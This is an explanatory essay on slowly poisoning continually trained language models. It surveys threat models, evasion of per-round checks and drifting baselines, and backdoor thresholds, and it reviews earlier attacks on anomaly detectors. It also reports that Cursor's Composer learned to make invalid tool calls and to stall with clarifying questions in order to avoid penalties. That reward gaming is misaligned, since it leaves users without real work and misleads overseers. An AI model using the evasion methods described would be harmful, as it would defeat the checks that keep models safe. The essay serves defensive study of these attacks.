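# Slow data poisoning of continually updated language models

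## What is slow poisoning, and which systems are exposed to it?

Slow poisoning is an attack on a language model that keeps training after its release. Each time the developer updates the model on new data, the attacker adds a few harmful examples to that data, counting on their effects to add up over weeks or months. These examples are mixed in with thousands or millions of ordinary ones, so a developer who inspects only the latest batch may see no reason to stop the update. It is not yet known whether such inspection can catch the attack at all, and there is little direct evidence, partly because few companies update their models this way yet.

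### How a model learns, and when it stops

A language model uses a network of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning adjusts them further using a smaller, selected set of material, such as well-written answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests come largely from fine-tuning.

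Most developers keep a leading model's weights fixed after its public release, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights, and a chatbot that appears to remember its user is reading notes from a separate database. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another reason is trust. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said of fixed weights in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

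Continual learning means training a model repeatedly on data that arrives over time, instead of once before release. One cycle of collecting new data, training on it and deploying the result is an update round, and the saved state of the model after a round is a checkpoint. (Some agents learn by storing memories while their weights stay put, which raises a related problem of its own.)

### Poison in one dose or in many

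Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because a poisoned model can pass every test that leaves out the trigger.

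Most well-known results are about single-pass attacks, in which all the poison is in one dataset and the developer trains on it once. For example, in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents could compromise a model with 13 billion weights.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 poisoned examples. In a single-pass attack, they are all in the same dataset, where a reviewer or a clustering program can compare them and detect that they resemble one another. If the attacker spreads them over 200 update rounds, each round contains only five. The drawback for the attacker is that clean data in later rounds may undo the effect of earlier poison, and the developer may change the filters partway through. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which the poison is split across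 successive stages of training one model.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's abilities and goals. For slow poisoning, these assumptions cover which data sources the attacker can write to, how much they can write and for how long, what they know, and what they want to achieve. Published attacks differ on all of these points, and a defense that works under one set of assumptions may fail under another.

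User feedback is the most direct route for slow poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a single user with no special access can plant lasting false facts through prompts and preference feedback, which rates one answer as better than another. The changed model is then served to everyone. Methods that learn from conversation itself increase the exposure. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) introduces a method that uses the user's next message as a hint about how the model should have answered. The method tends to ignore irrelevant follow-ups, but the paper acknowledges that it does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones.

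Ordinary chat queries can be enough to poison a model that updates its weights during a session. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) tested attacks that used only queries, and they succeeded more often with updates switched on than in matched sessions without them. Updating the model instead on unrelated text, or on benign text about the same topic, removed most of the increase, which is good evidence that the content of the attack queries caused it. Screening the inputs flagged every attack stream before the final request. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, missed every successful attack on the model Qwen3-8B. The experiment covered one session at a time, so it provides little evidence about poisoning spread over months of releases.

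An attacker without an account on the target system can publish web pages and wait for a crawler to collect them, or contribute to a shared dataset. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) singles out crowdsourced instruction datasets as a weak point for many popular models.

The poison budget is the number of examples, or the share of the data, that the attacker controls, either per round or in total. It matters which of these a paper reports. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) counts the user preferences that an attacker manipulates in each round, and proves that, for its own training method, the number needed to change the final model grows with the square root of the number of users. The paper interprets this as safety in numbers, which is true of the absolute number of preferences. But with a hundred times as many users, the attacker needs only ten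 times as many preferences, so the share of users the attacker must control falls to a tenth of what it was. The number of rounds also matters, since ten poisoned examples per round add up to 30 over three rounds and 10,000 over a thousand.

Attackers may know anything from nothing to everything about the system they target. The weakest attacker writes poison without knowing what will work. A stronger one has a copy of a similar model, or can test candidate poison against the developer's filter before submitting it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), which studies models that write a stream of claims into their weights, uses a fixed attacker in most of its tests. Its one adaptive attacker screens its lies against part of the defense beforehand. This imbalance is a concern for anyone relying on such results, because an attacker with hundreds of rounds has plenty of time to learn what gets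 through.

A backdoor is only one possible goal. An attacker may also want to weaken refusals, which a developer can at least measure with a standard set of dangerous requests, or to plant a false belief. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), further pretraining on poisoned text led models to answer "ball" where they had answered "puck". At poison ratios of 90% and above, models of every size tested gave the poisoned answer more than 55% of the time. Those ratios are far higher than a slow attack would use. The more useful finding for slow attacks is that belief shifted in steps across checkpoints instead of rising smoothly with exposure, so several rounds without a visible change don't rule out an effect from the poison.

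Subtly misaligned behavior is probably the hardest attacker's goal to test for. A coding model might write slightly less secure code, or an advice model might agree with users slightly too often, and each answer would still look defensible on its own.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The clearest public description of a fast update cycle comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. Training rewards the model when users accept its suggestions and penalizes it when they reject them. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, so showing a suggestion has a positive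 expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, which would add up to about 1,750 updates a year if it kept that pace without a break.

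Before release, the new checkpoint must pass Cursor's evaluation suites, including CursorBench, to make sure that there are "no significant regressions", since Cursor worries that the update might be worse than the previous version in unexpected ways. Jackson and colleagues describe no test for poisoned interactions and no limit on how far Composer may move from an early, trusted version. Cursor may well have undisclosed defenses, but the release check as described is a per-round defense, one that uses only the current round's data or the current update.

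Tab handles roughly 33 million requests in two hours, so a few hundred malicious accounts would be hard to spot, but they would also have less influence on the weights. Jackson and colleagues note that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress, which suggests that a small group would struggle to change the model's behavior on common tasks. Rare situations look more exposed because few honest users supply any signal there. This is inference, since neither Cursor post reports an attack.

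Cursor's Composer model has developed bad behavior without an attacker. At first, Cursor threw out training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. An attacker could try to cause similar drift on purpose, and would presumably choose a behavior that nobody monitors.

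### Most other models stay frozen between releases

In September 2025, Cursor regarded its practice as unusual. According to Jain, most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labelers, and gave users a new model only every few months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, says that the labs still throw away their most valuable data, the experience their models gain in use. So as of mid-2026 the leading general-purpose chatbots appear to have run on frozen weights, and Cursor was an exception. This may have changed in the second half of 2026.

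In January 2026, the startup Datawizz (2026) began selling a service that turns a company's production data, including user feedback, into training material for specialized models, with checks before each rollout. Data from one product can also be used to train a model for another. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* quotes Cursor on its part in training the general-purpose model Grok 4.5, and Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* says the model was enhanced with Cursor's coding data. Neither report says whether the data came from live users.

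Slow poisoning can also affect a model that is frozen between releases, if the developer trains each new release on fresh web pages or last quarter's conversations. Each release is then an update round that lasts months instead of hours, so the attacker gets fewer rounds and the developer has more time to look for poisoning.

### Safety work no longer comes last

When a model will be frozen at release, safety work comes last. The developer pretrains the model, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, tests it and releases it. The weights don't change after that, so the test results describe the model people use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on learning agents, calls this the last-mover advantage of safety interventions and argues that continual learning removes it. Training after release can teach a model things the developer had filtered out of its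 pretraining data, and can weaken the effects of safety training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that once a model keeps learning, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reported. The abstract of the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that many existing methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model.

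The essay on learning agents contrasts slow poisoning with today's fine-tuning through a company's interface, where a customer's entire dataset passes through the company's filters at once. A malicious user of a continually learning model could present the same material one item at a time, which the essay predicts would be much harder to detect. It reports no experiment testing this prediction.

How serious the loss is depends on which safety measures the developer repeats. A company could run its safety tests on every checkpoint or add a little safety training before each redeployment, and the essay suggests doing something like this training daily. But a thorough safety evaluation that takes weeks cannot fit inside a five-hour cycle, so most checkpoints would get a shorter one. The essay considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public agents whose updates are both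 opaque and unbounded, meaning that they can drift arbitrarily far from the version the company tested. Composer, a coding model with a public user base, already comes fairly close to that description.

### The Pravda network

There is no publicly documented case of slow poisoning in a deployed language model. The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot happened quickly. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025).

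The closest thing to a case of slow poisoning is the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project writes in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it had found the sites so unfriendly to human readers that machines seemed to be the intended audience. Researchers call this suspected tactic LLM grooming.

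Evidence of intent has grown since, though some of it concerns other operations. *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm. The plans include reference sites built to be collected into AI datasets, and an operation aimed at Germany with more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. A monthly quota resembles a poison budget per round. The plans don't prove that the operations had any effect on AI systems.

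The material does reach sources of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl holds about 2 billion items. Even if one crawl contained all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it.

It is unknown whether any model absorbed these pages. DFRLab gave a base model, one without chat training, the opening sentence of an article to see whether it could continue the text. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the test could not settle the question. Results for older propaganda were mixed. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that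 article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Recitation is an imperfect measure because a model can recite an article without repeating its claims elsewhere, or absorb a claim without being able to recite any page that made it.

Most of the public argument, however, is about what chatbots say when they can search the web. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and did not publish its full prompt set. In the paper's own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites, almost always in reply to narrow questions that better outlets had not covered. The paper attributes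 these results to such gaps in coverage, known as data voids, rather than to manipulation.

Later audits mostly reach similar conclusions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers. That figure is far higher, but it comes from topics that mainstream media barely cover, and the report also attributes the problem to search. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian, but the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those hostile-state citations.

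These studies give reason to doubt the more alarming accounts of Pravda's reach. They do not rule out an effect on training, because links in a model's answers come from live searches and reveal little about its weights. The network's material is in the archive, but nobody has shown that it has affected training.

Pravda also differs from slow poisoning of a continually updated model in that its pages accumulate in an archive, so a developer can examine years of them together before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing roughly that and excluding the network's sites by their web addresses. Feedback from thousands of user accounts has no web address to block, so a system like Cursor's would need some other way to recognize a common source.

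## How can a model go wrong when every round passes its check?

A developer who can't tell which accounts belong to an attacker can still measure how much each update changes the model and hold back any update that changes it too much. A slow attacker gets past this check by keeping every change small. Whether the changes add up to harm depends largely on how much of the damage benign training undoes each round.

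### The arithmetic of accumulation

Let d be the model's distance from its safe starting behavior. It could stand for the rise, in percentage points, in the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. In each round the poison adds a push p, and training on benign data removes a fraction r of the distance that has built up so far:

d(t) = (1 − r) d(t − 1) + p

The distance stops growing when the pull of the benign data, r × d, equals the push, p, so its limit is d = p/r. A model that starts at distance zero is at (p/r)(1 − (1 − r)^t) after t rounds, or p × t if the benign data doesn't pull.

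For illustration, suppose the push is 0.5, an alarm goes off if one round moves the model by more than 2, and harm begins at a distance of 10.

| Pull of benign data (r) | Limit of d | d after 20 rounds | Round in which d reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 8.3 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.4 | never |

The alarm never goes off in any of the three cases because no round moves the model by more than 0.5, so its record is the same whether or not the model becomes harmful. With this push, r = 0.05 is the boundary between models that become harmful and models that never do. Twenty-six rounds take less than six days at Cursor's fastest pace, and six and a half years for a model that gets a new release every three months.

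The alarm limits each round's push to 2. But pushes of that size still cause harm in round 7 when benign training undoes a tenth of the accumulated distance each round (r = 0.1). To prevent the harm, benign training would have to undo at least a fifth of the distance each round.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a formula of this form for a simple security system. Their detector keeps a running average of normal network requests, giving each new request a weight of 1/n, and flags any request too far from the average. An attacker who sends a share v of the traffic can drag the average toward a request that the detector would otherwise block. The expected push is v/n per request and the pull is (1 − v)/n, so the limit is v/(1 − v) times the distance the detector tolerates. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the average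 by at most about 5% of that distance in expectation, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker sends all the traffic, there is no pull, and the average moves at a constant speed without limit.

The proof assumes that benign traffic stays centered on the starting point and that the detector learns from all of it. The paper then drops the second assumption. As the average moves, the detector starts to reject some benign requests and stops learning from them, which weakens their pull back toward the starting point. The paper's safeguard restores a safe state and switches off learning once false alarms pass a set rate.

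For language models, r has to be measured. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still listed the weaknesses of continual learning among directions for future research.

### An alarm set for large jumps

Lowering the alarm threshold would stop many clean rounds, because clean updates also vary. Suppose, again as an illustration, that ordinary rounds move the model up or down at random, with moves normally distributed around zero and a standard deviation of 1. An alarm at 2 then goes off in about 5% of clean rounds and about 7% of rounds with a push of 0.5, a difference too small to be of much use. An alarm at 0.5 would stop more than 60% of clean rounds. But over 20 rounds, if nothing pulls the model back, the push adds up to 10, while the random moves partly cancel and typically leave the model only 4 or 5 from where it began. Methods that add up evidence across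 rounds try to use this difference.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) studies the same weakness in distributed training, where a server combines updates from many computers and an attacker controls some of them. The server can limit the attacker's influence in any one round with a rule such as taking the median update instead of the mean. But the attacker can hide small distortions within the normal variation between honest updates, and these build up over time. In a test on image classification, accuracy fell significantly under every such rule tested. The paper also proves that rules that ignore earlier rounds cannot fully prevent this. The attacker in the paper is unusually strong because it can see every honest computer's work before it acts. A user submitting feedback to a chatbot company would have to guess how much the other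 feedback varies.

### A baseline that moves with the poison

A check may also fail because it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. Once a slightly worse checkpoint passes, it becomes the standard for the next.

Medical statisticians know this problem from drug trials and call it bio-creep. A trial often has to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, the approved drugs can get steadily worse even though every trial succeeds. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same effect in diagnostic software that keeps changing. The simulation tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. A new version was acceptable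 if it improved one measure and lost no more than 5 percentage points on the other.

In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one of two measures and gained 1.25 on the other, with the measure that fell alternating each time. Each update was acceptable by itself, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Testing each version only against the last approved one consistently let both measures fall. Requiring each version to pass the test against every previously approved version limited the decline.

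Comparing every version only with the first did about as badly as approving everything in another simulation, where the software improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Presumably, a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still look acceptable beside the first. The stricter policies also assume a reasonably stable patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 follow-up on the same approval problem, warns that such error guarantees hold only if the data keeps the same distribution throughout, which is unlikely for data from a chatbot's users.

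Cursor may have this problem because its release tests seem to compare each checkpoint with the one before it, though Jackson and colleagues don't state the baseline. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, chance alone could easily shift the score by a point, so nobody would notice a loss of 0.1 points in one round. After 120 such rounds, or 25 days at Cursor's fastest pace, the loss would be 12 points.

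A developer can compare every later checkpoint with a fixed reference model, a trusted early checkpoint that later poisoning does not change. In the worked example above, an alarm for any distance greater than 2 from the starting behavior would go off in round 5 at all three values of r, including the one at which harm never occurs. Useful learning also moves a model away from its starting point, so the developer still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

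### Attacks whose parts are harmless alone

Some attacks have parts that do little damage until they are combined. A careful check of each part could then be right about that part and still miss the attack.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* provides an example in language models of up to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) planted a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts. RLHF on clean preference data then brought the success rate close to zero, so the finished model seemed safe. Poisoning 5% of the preference data and none of the fine-tuning data also had no meaningful effect. When both datasets were poisoned, the backdoor worked again. The paper calls this the single-attacker illusion. The experiments show that two or three separate doses of poison can interact, but they provide little evidence about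 hundreds of small ones.

The last part of an attack may contain no poison. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier for 1,000 steps on altered images that kept its accuracy in the normal range while making it sensitive to one later batch of clean images. A single update on that clean batch cut accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. When the researchers instead poisoned one batch without the build-up, accuracy fell only from 83.38% to 72.07%. They gave their attacker access to the model's weights and control of every image during the build-up, which is far more than a slow attacker would normally have.

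*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. The researchers trained the model to behave safely until someone updated it on benign data, which would have passed any inspection. After that update, its safety scores dropped, and they were still low after hundreds of further training steps. The drop also occurred with benign examples the researchers had not used to prepare the model. Here too, the attacker controlled the training itself.

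Even without an attacker, changes that look good separately can cause harm together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company had tested several changes separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The combined model also looked good in offline evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy.

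### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats harm as proportional to distance, but real training is not linear. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed three chat models during fine-tuning on two ordinary instruction datasets. The weights moved steadily in directions the paper links to unsafe behavior, but safety scores fell less steadily. Qwen3-8B's scores declined gradually and then collapsed on both datasets, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's did so on one dataset and declined more evenly on the other. A developer who extrapolated from the early rounds could expect much more warning before a collapse than they would get.

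Backdoors can appear even more suddenly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 malicious documents failed where 250 worked, largely regardless of the amount of clean data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but success was common from about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an attack on small add-on sets of weights went from barely detectable at 15 poisoned examples to more than 90% success at 23. These thresholds vary too much for any of them to serve as a general safe limit.

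Suppose an attacker adds five poisoned documents per round and the threshold lies between 100 and 250. The total reaches 100 in round 20 and 250 in round 50, so even a tester who knew the trigger might find nothing for the first 20 rounds. This assumes that documents from separate rounds add up as they do within one training run, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

Training metrics may give some warning before a model's behavior changes. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models learned misaligned behavior within a narrow window of training steps. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes on the weights, peaked well before the behavior changed. It is unclear whether this signal would still appear if the poison were only a tiny part of each round.

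The pull of benign data also varies with the behavior, so a single value of r is a simplification. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred benign examples restored good behavior in models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, for example on insecure code. Souly and colleagues, however, found that continued clean training wore down their backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One plausible reason for the difference is that almost any ordinary answer contradicts general malice, whereas ordinary data rarely contains the trigger and so does little to weaken the model's response to it. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how long poison lasts under later updates.

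Finally, benign training may pull the model away from its safe starting point. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the "elasticity" account of fine-tuning, in which models tend to revert to their pretraining behavior because they saw far more pretraining data than safety data. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety, and argues that training on one domain after another compounds the effect.

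Adding benign drift to the formula as a second push, b, raises the limit to (p + b)/r. The case that looked safe had p = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The poison alone would take that model to a distance of 5, and benign drift of 0.6 per round would alone take it to 6, both short of harm. Together they have a limit of 11, and the model reaches 10 in round 23, again without setting off the alarm.

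## What happened to earlier systems that kept retraining?

Long before anyone updated a language model every few hours, researchers built slow poisoning attacks against smaller systems that retrained on whatever data came in. Most of these systems were security detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs from it.

### The boiling frog

The best-known of these attacks targeted a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry internet traffic over long distances. The detector was designed to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns were enough to describe normal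 traffic. The detector raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit them.

An attacker planning to flood one route could first make its traffic more erratic. At the next retraining, PCA would model large swings on that route as normal variation, so the flood would be less likely to set off the alarm.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested poisoning on traffic from Abilene, a 12-node research network. The detector missed 4% of simulated floods after training on clean data, and 24% after training on a week of data in which the attacker had raised traffic along the target route by an average of 10%. The attacker needed to know only how much traffic passed through its own entry point to the network. Using more than four patterns to model normal traffic didn't help the detector.

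The researchers then spread the attack over several weeks, a version they named "boiling frog". When the attack increased total traffic along the target route by 5% each week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. According to the abstract of *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 paper on the same attack, poisoning gradually greatly reduced the extra traffic needed and made the attack only moderately longer.

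As a defense, the detector discarded the traffic it had flagged each week before retraining on the rest. But the detector doing the flagging had been trained on the previous week's traffic, so each week's extra traffic only had to get past a detector that had already trained on a smaller amount. PCA started from scratch at each retraining, so the filter was the only link between one week and the next.

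In *ANTIDOTE*, the fuller account of the attack, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested the slow version on simulated weeks of steady traffic. They used simulations because the real Abilene data changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for a detector, so a failure there is stronger evidence against it. That seems right, but steady traffic may also have helped the attacker, whose poisoned data never had to remain effective through a natural change in the network.

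### How ANTIDOTE resisted poisoning

ANTIDOTE is the same kind of detector, rebuilt with statistics that a few extreme values can't easily distort. Standard PCA finds the patterns with the largest variance, which an attacker can inflate by adding a few very large values. ANTIDOTE instead finds the patterns with the largest median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a probability curve that allows for more extreme values than the usual bell curve.

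Rubinstein and colleagues found that, with moderate amounts of added traffic, ANTIDOTE balanced missed attacks and false alarms far better than the original detector, which came close to guessing at random. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the contaminated training data and performed about as well as the original on clean traffic. The paper included an unrealistically strong attacker who could see the whole network and its future traffic. This attacker made the original detector miss 38% of floods by adding 10% to the traffic, and more than 90% by adding 30%.

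ANTIDOTE looks at one week of data at a time, so its success is evidence that per-round defenses can work. Kloft and Laskov were similarly hopeful in 2010 about their simpler detector, the running average described earlier. They found that a defender can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult by putting suitable limits on the attacker.

Later work on distributed training was less encouraging. In Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's 2020 experiments, which included medians, small distortions still got through in each round and built up. One likely reason for the difference is that their model carried its weights over from round to round. ANTIDOTE relearned its patterns every week, so a distortion could last only if fresh poison got past the filter again.

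### Filters that block a direction

If a filter never learns from the data it admits, can it hold out for any number of rounds? Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, answered this for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes by computing a weighted sum. The model updates its weights after every example:

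w(new) = w(old) + η × s × y × x

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and y is its label, +1 or −1. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the model's error. Each example therefore moves the weights in the direction of its input, or in the opposite direction if its label is −1.

An attacker who wants to move the weights to a particular target can keep submitting inputs that point straight at it until the weights reach it, as long as the filter admits such inputs, even if only very small ones. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so getting ten times closer takes a fixed number of extra examples. The paper calls this rapid poisoning.

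In other cases the attacker can't reach the target with any number of examples. This happens when all the admissible pushes lie in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and no point of the region lies in the direction of the target. The sum of any number of pushes is a multiple of their average, which also lies in the region, so the sum can't point toward the target.

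The paper applies this reasoning to four common defenses. In the table, "zero" means an input whose numbers are all zero. A filter that accepts every input close to zero also accepts small inputs in every direction, including the attacker's.

| Defense | What it does | Poisoning is rapid if | The target is out of reach if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Rejects inputs above a certain size | Always | Never |
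| Labeling oracle | Has a trusted annotator label every input | Small, correctly labeled inputs can push straight at the target | All admissible pushes lie in a convex region that misses the target's direction |
| Distance to centroid | Rejects inputs too far from the average of their class | The allowed distance is greater than the distance from either class average to zero | Both class averages push away from the target, and the allowed distance is too short to reverse that |
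| Slab | Rejects inputs too far from their class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | The allowed band for either class includes zero | Neither band includes zero, and along that line every admissible example pushes away from the target |

Like an alarm for large jumps, the norm bound limits the size of each step, which slows the attack but can't prevent it. A defense that blocks all movement in a direction works for any number of rounds. The two defenses based on class averages can do this because the averages come from clean data that the attacker never touched, and they stay fixed. In contrast, the poison shifted the Berkeley detector's baseline for normal data.

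Wang and colleagues also ran attacks on four datasets: breast cancer records, handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, and film reviews. The attacker added 80 to 200 poisoned examples, depending on the dataset. The norm bound was the weakest defense. The slab was potentially the strongest, since it could prevent the attacker from reaching the target even when it was loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

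In a second set of experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of a stream of examples and tried to cause as many errors as possible along the way. The damage depended heavily on how hard the task was. The paper gives two extreme cases in which a norm bound is the only protection. When the input is a single number and every clean example teaches the model the whole task, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. But when the input has 10,000 dimensions and each clean example teaches the model about only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples.

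The real datasets followed the same pattern, with the most errors on film reviews and the fewest on breast cancer records. Very strict filters did badly because they also threw away the clean examples that would have corrected the model. The lowest error rates mostly came from filters that kept 70% or 90% of the stream. The paper left neural networks and backdoors to future work.

### Water-plant detectors, first robust and then not

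The slides for *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (2018) compare a detector of the older PCA type with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder flags input as abnormal if it reconstructs it badly. When both detectors retrained on contaminated data, the autoencoder was affected less.

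Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested autoencoders that detect attacks on industrial control systems. Their data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment testbed in Singapore. In a typical attack, a sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, so the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The detector retrained only on readings that hadn't set off an alarm. The attacker controlled a sensor and changed its readings gradually, so that each retraining moved the detector closer to accepting the false value. The attacker also knew everything about the detector and could try out each step on a copy first.

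None of the ten attacks could be hidden at full strength. Many were extreme. Normal readings ran from 0 to 1, and one attack changed the water level reading to 1.81. Four attacks went undetected after the researchers shrank them, though one of those was so small that the detector missed it even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold blocked the other.

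The paper offers two explanations. The first is that water level and water flow physically depend on each other, so a false level reading has to agree with the flow readings around it. The second is that the network was small. With so few weights, the attacker couldn't change the model's response to one reading without also changing its response to normal data, which set off false alarms.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) soon overturned this result. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, they returned to the same testbed and hid all seven of the attacks they tried. The simpler of their two algorithms moves the false reading toward its goal in the largest steps that don't set off the alarm. It hid all seven attacks when the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time, and six when it processed 10, 20 or 30. None of these attacks needed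 more than 39 poisoned samples.

Several things had changed between the studies:

- The first study used the attacks as recorded at the plant. The second simulated them on clean data, because the recordings don't show what the true readings were during an attack.
- The second study left out three of the original ten attacks, including two that had pushed a reading more than 20 times beyond its normal range. None of its simulated attacks moved a reading by more than the width of that range.
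- The detector had a different final layer, and the researchers trained it differently.

With so many changes at once, it's hard to tell which mattered most. But more sensors can't be a reliable defense, because two of the attacks in the second study succeeded even though the detector used the same four sensors that had blocked poisoning in the first.

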